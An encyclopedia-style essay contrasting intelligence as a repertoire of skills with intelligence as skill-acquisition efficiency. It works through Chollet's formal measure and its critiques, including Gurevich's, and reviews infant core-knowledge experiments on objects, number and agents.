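# Intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency versus a repertoire of learned skills

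## Two meanings of general intelligence

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), "general intelligence" has two meanings. A system may count as generally intelligent because it does many different things well, or because it quickly learns to do things it could not do before. People who have one of these properties tend to have the other, so everyday speech uses a single word for both, but machines can have one without the other. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) proposed that a system's intelligence is its skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently it turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes the latest of the tests that grew out of his proposal, still treats intelligence as efficiency. A system's repertoire is the stock of skills and knowledge it already has, however it acquired them.

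Suppose two learners reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten example games and the other after ten million. Judged only by their repertoires, they are equally intelligent. By Chollet's definition, the ten-game learner is much more intelligent, provided the two started with similar knowledge. If it had already spent years on a nearly identical game, its quick progress would be weak evidence of intelligence.

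*Agent Plasticity* (2026) let AI agents improve at chess, Go and Hex, and compared how well they played with how much the learning cost. The best player and the cheapest learner were different models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved most cheaply, by an estimated 298 percentage points per $1,000 of learning cost. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 improved by only 57 points per $1,000 but reached the highest level of play. Dollars are a rough stand-in for experience, since they depend on what each company charges.

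### Skill and the ability to learn

For most of AI's history, researchers have worked with the repertoire meaning. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI in 1968 as the science of getting machines to do tasks that would take intelligence if people did them. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, observes that most research fits this definition, and that researchers therefore evaluate a system by checking whether it does the task well. This approach has served engineering well, but it has also produced machines that solve the tasks without having intelligence, which he calls an anomaly. Adding more tasks does not obviously help. Hernández-Orallo imagines a robot that recognises whether it is facing a chess board or a bridge table and switches to the right program. Even with programs for a thousand games, the robot would have no way of learning another.

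The learning tradition is at least as old. Turing (1950) divided the adult mind into its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience, and suggested that programmers write only the initial state. They would build a "child machine", teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He hoped there was "so little mechanism in the child brain" that programming something like it would be easy, and he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. He left open whether to make the child machine as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logical inference from the start.

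John McCarthy, another founder, defined AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". Hernández-Orallo rewrote this without the idea of intelligence, requiring instead that machines "do tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Chollet contrasts the rewritten version with Minsky's definition and presents it as a paraphrase of McCarthy, although Hernández-Orallo presents it as going beyond McCarthy. McCarthy himself believed that the key to generality was better knowledge bases, so his view does not fit neatly into either camp. The psychologist Woodrow summed up the learning view by defining intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", a phrase that *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) repeats. There is also a practical reason to favor this view, because the space of possible skills is effectively unbounded, as *AI Must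 Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) points out, and nobody could test them all.

Psychologists make a similar distinction, which goes back to Raymond Cattell. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new situations without relying much on prior knowledge. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has learned. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), fluid reasoning on average peaks and declines earlier in life, while crystallized knowledge holds up for longer. Cattell also proposed an "investment hypothesis", on which fluid ability contributes to the learning that produces crystallized knowledge. Chollet maps the two traditions in AI onto this pair. The mapping is useful, but the investment hypothesis covers only the influence of fluid ability on knowledge. How far knowledge in turn makes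 people or machines better at learning is a separate and harder question.

Whether "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) already exists can depend on which meaning is used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper checked this claim against several families of definitions, and it passed only on those that count performance, not on those that count how efficiently a system acquires skills. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the details are open to dispute, but the definitions would still disagree even if many of the scores changed.

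### How engineers can buy skill

Chollet's main argument against measuring skill alone is that engineers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like by giving it more priors or more experience. Priors are relevant information the system holds before it meets the task, and experience is new, relevant information it receives about the task while learning it.

Chollet's example of skill that came from priors is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People designed its method of searching through possible moves, and neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it carried over to anything except similar board games.

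To illustrate the role of experience, he describes a lookup table in which each entry pairs a situation in a video game with a good action. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar stored situation and copies its action. The program does generalize a little, because the match need not be exact. But how far it generalizes depends entirely on a fixed rule for judging similarity, which more data never changes. With unlimited data, one can fill the table so densely that every situation in the game is close to some entry. The program will then play the game very well, but its ability to handle anything outside the table will not have changed.

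Chollet thinks OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, is a similar real case. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

Strong chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, or with a predisposition for chess in particular, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that could have been used to learn many other skills. The same inference doesn't hold for a program that acquired its skill in a different way. In Deep Blue's case, the engineers had the general ability. Hernández-Orallo likewise says that it was really the research team, with the help of a powerful computer, who defeated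 Kasparov. Chollet uses this point to answer a long-standing complaint about the "AI effect", the habit of denying that an achievement took intelligence as soon as a machine manages it. He thinks the complaint confuses the process of intelligence, which in this case took place in the programmers, with its product.

### What happens in training and after it

How well the argument applies to current AI depends on how current AI learns. Most current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit a body of examples or earn a high score. Generalization is success on cases that differ from those in training, and it comes in degrees. Chollet places an image classifier that can tell new photographs of cats from new photographs of dogs near the bottom of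 the scale. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would rank higher. He places people at the top, since they can take up tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have met before.

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous body of human writing, a stage called pre-training. A base model is a language model that answers without extended reasoning. A reasoning model is trained further, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the result, and the training procedure uses the score to make the steps behind good answers more likely. The model learns to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. Test-time compute is all the computation a system uses on a problem after training, whether for reasoning or for searching through candidate solutions.

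This makes the two learners harder to compare. A language model that picks up a new game from ten examples has already trained on a large share of what people have written. Whether it counts as the ten-example learner or the ten-million-example learner depends on whether that earlier training is included.

It also shows a weakness in the argument that data can produce skill without generalization. The lookup table's rule for similarity is fixed, whereas training a neural network changes which situations the network treats as alike. If enough varied data improves the network's measure of similarity, then data can produce generalization as well as skill. In 2019, Chollet thought the evidence was against this, and he described the deep learning systems of the time as conceptually similar to his table. He allowed that later work might show stronger generalization in their successors.

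### Two explanations of fast learning

Ilya Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI, described a human version of the puzzle to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview titled *Ilya Sutskever*. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever said that today's models resemble the first. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered that some people just have "it".

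That answer is close to the compact-capacity view, on which efficient learning comes from a small mechanism that works across domains with little domain knowledge, and the 100-hour student has a better one. On the rival prior-skill view, efficient learning results from broad earlier learning and weakens as tasks move away from what that learning covered. The 100-hour student had then already learned a lot that was useful for programming, and the 100 hours don't include the time that took. The truth could be a mixture, but the two views lead to different predictions on four points that experiments can check.

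The two meanings lead to different expectations about the size of the system. If general intelligence is a compact capacity, it should fit in a small system, and enlarging that system should add to its repertoire without making it learn much faster. Turing's guesses about storage fit this view. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits, about 125 megabytes, to do well at his imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. If fast learning depends on earlier learning, however, the system has to store the results of that learning, and small systems should learn slowly outside a narrow speciality. A large system's success is not enough to settle the question, because, as *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) notes, a very large fixed system could in principle absorb a whole range of tasks during training and then never adapt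 to anything.

Experimenters can also remove familiar priors, for example by keeping the logic of a puzzle but swapping its recognisable objects for arbitrary symbols, or by reversing a rule that everyday life has taught. This should slow a learner with a compact capacity only slightly, but a learner that depends on prior skill should slow down a lot. Chollet cites a human case. People are very good at small versions of the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of points, and they seem to do it by perception. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Since the change to the problem looks minor, people must have relied heavily on a familiar perceptual strategy to find the shortest route. This is evidence against a capacity that needs no priors, which Chollet considers impossible anyway because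 any learner has to assume something about its data. But it does not show that people learned these priors, since evolution may have supplied them.

The two views also predict different transfer to distant tasks. If the capacity is compact, a system that learns grid puzzles quickly should also learn unfamiliar card games or an invented language quickly, and improving it on one should improve it on the rest. On the prior-skill view, the advantage should fade as tasks get further from what the system learned before. Sutskever gave Patel an argument for a compact capacity. People learn mathematics and coding well, although neither existed for most of human evolution, so he doubts that a complicated inherited prior explains it. The argument is stronger against inherited priors than against skills learned in childhood, since a student comes to programming after many years of language, arithmetic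 and games. Sutskever also says that even fifteen years of life contain a tiny fraction of the data in pre-training. This is a serious point, but it leaves open how much of the child's data was relevant.

Finally, the views differ on what broader training should do. If prior skill explains fast learning, training on new kinds of task should speed up learning of further tasks, especially those similar to the new ones. If a compact capacity explains it, broader training should add skills without much changing the speed of learning. But a system might acquire that capacity through broad training, in which case learning would speed up for a while, on similar and dissimilar tasks alike, and then level off. So showing that broader training helps would not decide between the views without also showing whether the benefit shrinks as tasks become less similar to those added.

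How suddenly new AI abilities might appear depends partly on whether fast learning comes from a compact capacity or from a repertoire of learned skills. A system built with a compact capacity could become good at many kinds of work at about the same time, including work nobody had trained it to do. Sutskever described to Patel a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows very little and goes off to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. If fast learning is mostly a product of the repertoire, abilities should arrive as training covers them, and a list of what the developer has trained on would be a fair guide to what comes next. Progress would then be more predictable but not necessarily slow, because developers can widen training quickly and many copies of one model could, as Patel suggests, learn different jobs at once and pool what they have learned.

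## How skill-acquisition efficiency is defined

Measuring how efficiently a system learns requires knowing what it started with, what experience it received, and how much the test differed from its practice. Chollet combined these in a formula. Roughly, a system's intelligence at a task is its skill multiplied by the generalization difficulty, divided by the sum of its priors and its experience. Its overall intelligence is the average over many tasks. Nobody can calculate this number for a real system, but the formula has definite consequences for how knowledge counts toward intelligence, some of which are hard to see in the informal definition.

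### Systems and the programs they write

In the formalism, a task is anything that generates situations and scores responses to them. Chess is a task, and a board position is a situation. An intelligent system produces a skill program, which takes a situation and returns a response. For example, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system in this sense, and the finished network for one game is a skill program. The formalism attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that produced it. Deep Blue would be a skill program, and its engineers would be the intelligent system that produced it.

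At each step of training, the task generates a situation, the system writes a new skill program without having seen that situation, and the program responds. The task then returns a score and some feedback, which may be complete, partial or blank, and the system updates itself. Chollet calls the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum. When training ends, the system writes one last program and takes no part in the evaluation. That program's skill is its average total score over all possible runs of the evaluation. A school exam, where pupils go on thinking and adapting during the test, would belong to the training phase in this formalism, with blank feedback.

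The evaluator chooses a threshold θ for each task and a value ω for reaching it. A skill program counts as solving the task if its score reaches θ. A system's scope is the set of tasks that have some value and that it can learn to solve. For simplicity, Chollet assumes that the system starts every task in the same initial state and carries nothing over from the previous one.

### Information as program length

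Chollet measures priors, experience and generalization difficulty as amounts of information, using algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a string s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it.

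The relative version of H(s), written H(s | t), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given t as input. It is close to zero if t contains everything needed to write s, and close to H(s) if t is irrelevant. Since programs are strings too, H(s | t) can measure how much of one program someone still has to write if they already have another.

Let S be the shortest program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation, and let F be the shortest program that performs optimally on the training situations. The generalization difficulty of the task is then

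GD = H(S | F) / H(S)

If the simplest program that fits the training also passes the evaluation, GD is zero. If that program doesn't help at all, GD is close to 1. Chollet calls GD the fraction of the solution's complexity that F "explains", but his formula gives the fraction that F leaves unexplained. He must have meant the formula, because he goes on to say that a task with high GD requires behaviour very different from the simplest behaviour that fits the training.

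The simplest program that fits the training data can fail on new cases, even though people usually expect simple theories to generalize well. In Chollet's example, the training data are two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest programs that fit them answers "true" whenever the number is above zero. The evaluation then uses −0.1, which this program gets wrong because the right answer is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. The shortest program leaves out any information it doesn't need to fit the training data, and the evaluation may require some of that information. The example shows only that this can happen. If the right answer for −0.1 had been "false", the short program would have been right and the longer one wrong.

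The final formula uses a stricter version of GD, which also supplies the system as it was before training, written M₀:

GD = H(S | F, M₀) / H(S)

This prevents developers from getting credit for novelty that they had already prepared the system to handle. The formula for priors uses M₀ as well:

P = (H(S) − H(S | M₀)) / H(S)

P is the share of the solution that the initial system already supplies. Its numerator is the algorithmic mutual information, which *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as the number of bits of description that two objects can share. Irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing to P, so a system that has memorised an encyclopedia loses very little on a puzzle that the encyclopedia doesn't help solve.

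Experience is a sum over the steps of training. If Mₜ is the system at step t and dₜ is the data it receives at that step, then

E = Σ (H(S | Mₜ) − H(S | Mₜ, dₜ)) / H(S)

Each term is how much the new data could reduce what the system still lacks if the system used the data perfectly. E therefore measures the information available to the learner, whether or not the learner absorbed it. If a learner misses a hint worth ten bits and later gets the same hint again, those ten bits count twice. Once it has absorbed the hint, further repeats add nothing. Chollet compares a learner that picks up everything in the first ten steps of a curriculum with one that needs a hundred. All hundred steps count toward the slow learner's experience, but only the first ten count toward the fast learner's.

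The complete measure is

Intelligence = average over tasks of ( ω × θ × Σ pr(C) × GD / (P + E) )

where pr(C) is the probability of a curriculum C, and the sum covers only the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold. A learner that gets there half the time therefore earns about half the score. A second version replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach on each task.

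### Three learners

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the formula works, and the arithmetic is not Chollet's. Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long, skill and value are both 1, and each learner is certain to reach the threshold.

| Learner | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | P + E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (quick) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
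| B (knowledgeable) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C (slow) | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

C starts with the same knowledge as A but misses some of the information in the data, so it needs 140 bits of experience to learn the 90 bits it lacks. It therefore scores lower than A, as it should. Surprisingly, B has the lowest score even though it needs the least experience.

Even a very good learner cannot have both a small P and a small E if it is deterministic (makes no random choices) and ends up with the shortest solution. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Leonid Levin was the first to prove that processing cannot create information about something else, apart from a small tolerance. The system's own rules are already part of M₀, so any of the solution's 100 bits that were not in M₀ must have come from the data, and E counts at least that many. P +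 E is therefore at least 1, give or take small constants that accumulate over the steps.

A random system could gain information by a lucky guess, but *Algorithmic Statistics* shows that the chance of gaining d bits this way is at most roughly 2 to the power of −d, or about one in a million for 20 bits. P + E can also fall below 1 if the system passes the threshold with a program longer than the shortest one, because it may then never acquire all the information in the shortest program.

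A and B both have a P + E of exactly 1, so neither wastes any data. B's extra priors do not increase the denominator, because they reduce the experience it needs by the same amount. The scores differ only because B has a lower GD, which leaves out whatever the initial system already supplies. GD can hardly exceed the share of the solution that the system lacks at the start, so with priors of 0.80, B cannot score much above 0.20 on this task however well it learns.

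B could even be A at a later date. If A first studied related material and picked up 70 bits relevant to this task, it would start with priors of 0.80, and its score could drop from 0.30 to 0.10 although its way of learning had not changed. *On the universal definition of intelligence* raises a similar objection about people. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so defining intelligence by learning efficiency seems to imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chollet's formula makes the problem worse, because an adult who learned as well as a child could still score lower due to having more relevant knowledge.

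The formula does not specify whether what a language model learns in pre-training counts as priors or experience. It counts as priors if the initial system is the trained model, and as experience if the initial system is the untrained network. This choice also changes generalization difficulty (GD), so the two scores may differ.

A system with a lot of knowledge need not score badly overall, because the measure is an average over a scope of tasks, and B's knowledge may bear on only a few of them. But if a system's earlier learning was broad enough to help with most tasks in the scope, its GD is lower on most of them. On the prior-skill view, this broad learning is what makes a system quick to learn. So a finding that broad earlier learning explains a system's fast learning would not show that the system is intelligent by Chollet's definition, and might show that it is not.

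### Where knowledge ends and learning begins

Chollet divides the priors that people are born with into low-level priors such as reflexes, knowledge of the world, and "meta-learning priors", which govern how people learn. Meta-learning priors include assumptions about cause and effect, and the assumption that information is organised in modules and hierarchies. He argues that a fair test should control for knowledge but not for meta-learning priors, because these priors are the intelligence that the test is meant to measure.

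In the formula, M₀ is the entire initial system, including its rules for updating itself and for writing skill programs. A learning rule that carries information about the solution therefore raises P and lowers GD, just as a memorised fact would.

Taking learning strategies out of M₀ might repair this, but it would require deciding what counts as a strategy, and that decision can reverse a ranking. Suppose 70 of B's 80 bits count as learning strategies. Without those bits, its priors are 0.10 and its experience is still 0.20. Its score is then at least 0.10 divided by 0.30, or 0.33, since recalculating GD could only raise it. B moves from last place to first only because some of its information has been relabeled.

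Chollet concedes in a footnote that the boundary between knowledge and strategies for learning is subjective, because knowledge makes it easier to acquire skills. For example, one can treat the neural machinery that people use to navigate in two dimensions as either knowledge about the external world or a specialised learning strategy. This ambiguity matters more for trained neural networks than for people, because a network stores what it learns about the world and about how to learn in the same weights. The compact-capacity view is that the mechanism behind efficient learning contains little domain knowledge, so it depends on some form of the distinction.

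### The choice of language

The most detailed formal critique is *On a measure of intelligence*, by the logician Yuri Gurevich (2024). He likes the informal definition but finds the formalization unconvincing, and observes that Chollet proves no theorems with it. His main objection concerns the programming language in which program length is measured. Switching languages changes complexity by at most an additive constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other. Theorists usually ignore this constant, but it can be arbitrarily large, and GD is a ratio. Gurevich takes a task whose GD is 1/100 in one language and moves to a language in which every complexity is a million bits higher. GD becomes 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost exactly 1, so the same task goes from nearly the lowest possible difficulty to nearly the highest.

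A million bits is an extreme case, but a small constant can also change the ranking of the three learners. If every program in a language had to open with the same meaningless 100-bit preamble, every complexity would rise by 100 bits. The preamble would cancel out of the numerators of P and E, which are differences, but not out of GD or the length of the solution. A's score would become 1.30, B's 1.10 and C's about 0.87, so B would now beat C. (P + E would fall to 0.50 for A and B, because the constants would no longer be small compared with the solution.) The preamble would hardly matter for a solution a million bits long, but it might for the short rules behind small puzzles.

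Gurevich accepts that one could, in principle, settle on a single language with as little built-in information as possible. Even then, no program could calculate H or approximate it to within a fixed error. If a computable function always stayed within N bits of H, subtracting N from it would give a computable lower bound for H. Every such bound is known to stay below some fixed value, so H would too, but H grows without limit.

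The length of any working program is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. Contestants in the 2025 Google Code Golf Championship wrote the shortest programs they could for the 400 training puzzles in Chollet's original collection of grid puzzles. In *ARC-GEN*, Moffitt (2025) describes how he generated 100,000 examples to check that the programs followed the real rules and did not just store the known answers. The winning entries set an upper limit on the length of the shortest Python solution to each puzzle. They do not give a value for GD, because upper limits on the top and bottom of a fraction do not limit the fraction itself.

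### Versions that a computer can calculate

Researchers who want to calculate a score have had to replace the uncomputable parts. Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, proposed a "g-index" for systems that write programs as diagrams, in which boxes represent ready-made operations and arrows show the flow of data. They measure performance by how closely a system's diagram matches a correct one. Generalization difficulty depends on how much the correct diagram differs from the most similar one in the training data. They treat priors as a fixed constant. They measure experience as the logarithm of the computation used in training, which Chollet's formula does not include.

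Venkatasubramanian and colleagues set the remaining constants by looking at trends in their experiments. Working through their formula suggests that a developer can still reach a high score by brute force, which Chollet's definition was supposed to prevent, although they say the formula makes this hard. If a developer increases the computation spent on each group of training tasks a thousandfold, from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations, a test task's contribution to the index falls by at most about 18 percent. If the extra computation raises the match with the correct diagram from 80 to 90 percent, the contribution is multiplied by about 1.8, which far outweighs that reduction.

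*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures only difficulty. It starts from a very large set of possible functions from inputs to outputs and considers what share of the functions that fit the training data also do well on the test. The smaller the share, the more information a learner needs beyond the training data. For instance, if one in 1,024 of the functions that fit does well, the learner needs ten more bits. GD instead starts from the single simplest program that fits, but the idea is similar.

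Boopathy and colleagues estimate around 10⁴¹ bits for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs to classify, and around 10¹⁴⁵ bits for Omniglot, a test in which a system has to learn to recognise 20 handwritten characters from one example of each. These figures are far larger than any practical model because the starting set includes every function up to a certain fineness of detail. They say that their measure is not meant to be numerically precise. The ranking is more interesting than the figures, since it puts learning new, simple characters from single examples far above classifying complicated photographs.

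The result still depends on the set of functions one starts from. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) makes this explicit by measuring the guidance a task requires relative to a chosen set. Classifying ImageNet takes less guidance starting from convolutional networks, whose design already suits images, than from neural networks in general. The choice of set matters here in much the same way as the choice of language does in Gurevich's objection. One can choose a sensible set and compare tasks consistently, but the measured guidance will still depend partly on that choice.

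### Thresholds, scopes and values

Even if every quantity were computable, people could disagree about which tasks to include and how much weight to give each. A system that learns spatial tasks efficiently and verbal ones slowly will rank above or below a system with the opposite strengths, depending on the weights. The average also doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so a system that can learn only three kinds of task, but learns them efficiently, gets a high average over its own narrow scope. Chollet avoids this by requiring that any comparison use one scope that all the systems share, so breadth affects the result only through the choice of scope.

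He thinks such a choice is unavoidable. Under the No Free Lunch theorem, all optimization algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so an algorithm can only be good relative to some range of problems. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who do well on one test of fitness tend to do well on others, and human bodies cope with many activities that evolution never prepared them for, but they would not survive on Venus or in most of the universe. He thinks human thought is general in the same limited way, and that human-relevant tasks are the only scope people can meaningfully assess at present.

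Chollet's formula counts the experience a learner needs to reach a stated threshold of skill, so the choice of threshold can also affect which of two learners scores higher. *On the universal definition of intelligence* describes one student who learns quickly at first but slows down after mastering 90 percent of a subject, and another who starts slowly but is faster from that point on. The first may score higher if the threshold is 80 percent and the second if it is 100, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between those thresholds. The paper uses the example to object that learning efficiency presupposes a constant rate of learning, but Chollet's formula does not assume one. The paper is also mistaken in saying that the definition assumes unlimited data and computation, since Chollet treats unlimited data as a way of faking intelligence.

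Chollet anticipated much of this. He writes that many definitions of intelligence may be valid, that his is not the "one true" definition, and that he is not seeking broad consensus. He wants a definition that researchers can use to build systems and tests around efficient learning, and he quotes the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. Gurevich ends up close to this position. He thinks that algorithmic information theory can inspire the approach but is not really its foundation.

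This is a reasonable defence against the complaint that nobody can compute the formula. It is weaker against a question from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to when Gurevich sought his opinion of the definition. The usual answer would be the ability to learn quickly, but the formula doesn't measure that as most people understand it, because A scores three times as high as B even though they make equally good use of their data. The formula comes closer to measuring how much a system can get out of its data, beyond the simplest rule that fits, in areas where it starts with little relevant knowledge, which may be worth measuring.

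Because measuring prior knowledge in full is impractical, Chollet advises researchers to compare only systems with similar priors, set the same threshold for all of them, and see which needs the least experience to reach it. This rules out comparing A with B but allows comparing A with C, where the formula's result matches common sense. The difficulty is then in designing the test, which must state every prior it assumes and assume only those that people and machines can both bring to it. To meet that requirement for people, Chollet relied on core knowledge, the assumptions about objects, agents, number and space that some psychologists attribute to infants.

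## What infants know, and why the tests assume it

Chollet wants a test to leave out anything people have to learn, so that the priors of people and machines are comparable. That excludes words, arrows, cats and dogs, and games that people may have practised, such as chess. It would also exclude a puzzle in which the player guides a mouse to some cheese, because knowing what mice eat makes the puzzle easier. A system that lacks some of the priors a test assumes can still take it at a disadvantage, but a system with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes shouldn't take it.

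The remaining knowledge is innate, and psychologists disagree about what it includes. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke is the best-known advocate of core knowledge theory. Chollet conceded that psychologists had not yet established the exact list of innate priors, but he thought the theory was credible enough to build a test on.

### Objects, agents, number and space

According to the theory, infants have a few separate systems for understanding different kinds of thing. Chollet's summary lists four:

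- The object system divides a scene into things that move as connected wholes, do not appear from nowhere or vanish, cannot pass through each other, and affect each other only by contact.
- The agent system picks out things that have goals and pursue them efficiently. Someone who watches one moving shape follow another may see a chase.
- The number system represents small numbers of things, whether seen or heard, and can compare, add and subtract them.
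- The geometry system handles distance, direction, and whether one thing is inside another.

Chollet expects any such list to be short. Natural selection encodes information in genes slowly, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time, so he thinks people share most of their core knowledge with other animals. Spelke's own list is a little longer. In her 2022 book *What Babies Know*, she describes six systems, for objects, places, number, geometric forms, agents and social beings, and argues that language later lets children combine what these systems represent.

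### Measuring surprise by looking time

Infants of a few months cannot answer questions and are bad at reaching for things, so most of the evidence about what they know comes from how long they look. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, infants see one event that fits an expectation and one that violates it. Many experiments begin with habituation, in which the experimenter repeats an event until the infant's looking time falls to a set level. If infants reliably look longer at the violation, and the experiment has appropriate controls, researchers conclude that they have the expectation (Baillargeon, Li and colleagues, 2009, *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*). The controls are important because infants may also look longer at something that is new or familiar, or when there is more of it.

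The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about eight months do not search for hidden objects, and concluded that they do not know the objects still exist. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, tested this without requiring infants to search. They habituated the infants to a screen by swinging it back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest, and then put a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box. In the impossible event, it swung all the way through the space where the box was. The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event, even though they had already lost interest in the full swing. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, used the same method with younger infants.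 The older group looked longer at the impossible event, as did the infants in the younger group who had habituated quickly.

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, proposed a simpler explanation. An infant who has not yet lost interest in a familiar event may prefer to see it again, and the impossible event contained the familiar full swing. They habituated each of 36 infants to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a swing that stopped at a block, or a full swing that seemed to pass through one. They then showed all the infants these three events and a swing that stopped early for no visible reason. Because the familiar event varied between infants, they could separate the effects of familiarity and impossibility. They concluded that preferences for novel and familiar events explained the looking times.

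This weakens the drawbridge experiment considerably, but other evidence supports the same conclusion about hidden objects. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed 4-month-olds objects that passed behind two narrow screens, either moving continuously or skipping the gap between the screens. They compared how long the infants looked at one object and at two, and found evidence that infants use continuity of motion to judge whether an object is the same one they saw before. They found no evidence that infants also use the relation between an object's speed and how long it stays hidden. The philosopher Butterfill lists other evidence that infants of four and five months keep track of briefly hidden objects, including where they look in anticipation and whether they complete a reach after the object is out of sight. This knowledge is patchy at first, and infants of around three months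 are rather poor at predicting whether an object moving behind a screen should show through an opening in the middle of the screen.

### Addition and goals

In 1992 Karen Wynn reported that five-month-olds can add and subtract. Education Week's *Q & A* (1992) with her says she studied 64 infants. In the addition condition, an infant saw a doll on a small stage, a screen hid it, and a hand placed a second doll behind the screen. The screen then dropped to reveal either one doll or two, and infants looked longer at the wrong number. They could have done so because they expected only that the number would change, so Wynn showed 16 infants the same addition, this time revealing two or three dolls. Down To Earth's *And now calculating babies* reports that they looked longer at three.

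The behaviour has replicated, but its interpretation is still in dispute. Simon, Hespos and Rochat, in *Do infants understand simple arithmetic*, got the same result, and found that infants were sensitive to impossible outcomes whether or not the objects changed identity behind the screen. They noted that infants' knowledge of how physical objects behave could explain this without arithmetic. An infant who remembers two hidden objects and expects objects to persist would be surprised to see only one, even with no concept of number. If so, Wynn's experiment is further evidence for the object system, and Chollet's list counts the same ability twice.

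Others have suggested explanations that need even less knowledge. Science News' *Numbers in Mind* reports doubts about whether infants track the number of dolls or their total surface area. In *How infants process addition and subtraction events*, experimenters showed infants results of zero, one, two and three objects. The looking times could mean that infants add and also look longer at more objects. They could also mean that infants don't add, but look longer both at more objects and at familiar displays. However, when experimenters put the objects on a rotating tray, so that infants could not predict each one's position, infants still looked longer at the impossible totals.

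The experiments are good evidence that infants keep track of two or three hidden things, but weaker evidence that they do sums, because an infant who was only keeping track would also notice a wrong result. Live Science's *Baby Brains are Wired For Math* says that brain recordings from 24 infants who watched puppets being added and removed settle the debate, but the recordings leave it open for the same reason. Moore and Cocas (2006) fairly say that the behaviour can be replicated but that its interpretation as calculation is controversial.

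The classic experiment on how infants understand agents is Amanda Woodward's from 1998. Infants watched a hand repeatedly reach for one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. Infants looked longer when the hand followed its old path to a new toy than when it took a new path to the old toy, which suggests that they had remembered the goal and not just the movement. They did not show this pattern when a rod replaced the hand. But by five or six months, infants have seen many hands pick things up, so the result doesn't show that they were born expecting hands to have goals.

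### Inherited or learned early

In all of these studies, the infants could have already learned a lot from experience, since even a five-month-old has been awake for more than a thousand hours. According to constructivist accounts, which descend from Piaget's, infants use more general ways of learning to build concepts such as the persistence of objects from experience. The gaps in what three-month-olds expect fit this account, although they would also fit an inherited system that takes time to mature. Commentators on Spelke's book have argued with her about how much of core knowledge learning could explain and whether the systems belong to perception or to thought.

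Researchers cannot control everything a human infant sees, but they can with newly hatched chicks. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Justin Wood, Spelke and colleagues raised chicks in a virtual world where objects never passed behind one another. The chicks still behaved as though hidden objects persist. Other chicks grew up seeing objects jump to a different place whenever they were out of view, and these chicks also behaved as though objects stay where they were hidden. This is strong evidence that at least one animal inherits an expectation about objects. It makes a similar inheritance in humans more plausible, but chicks walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, while human infants are helpless for months and have less need to be born with such knowledge.

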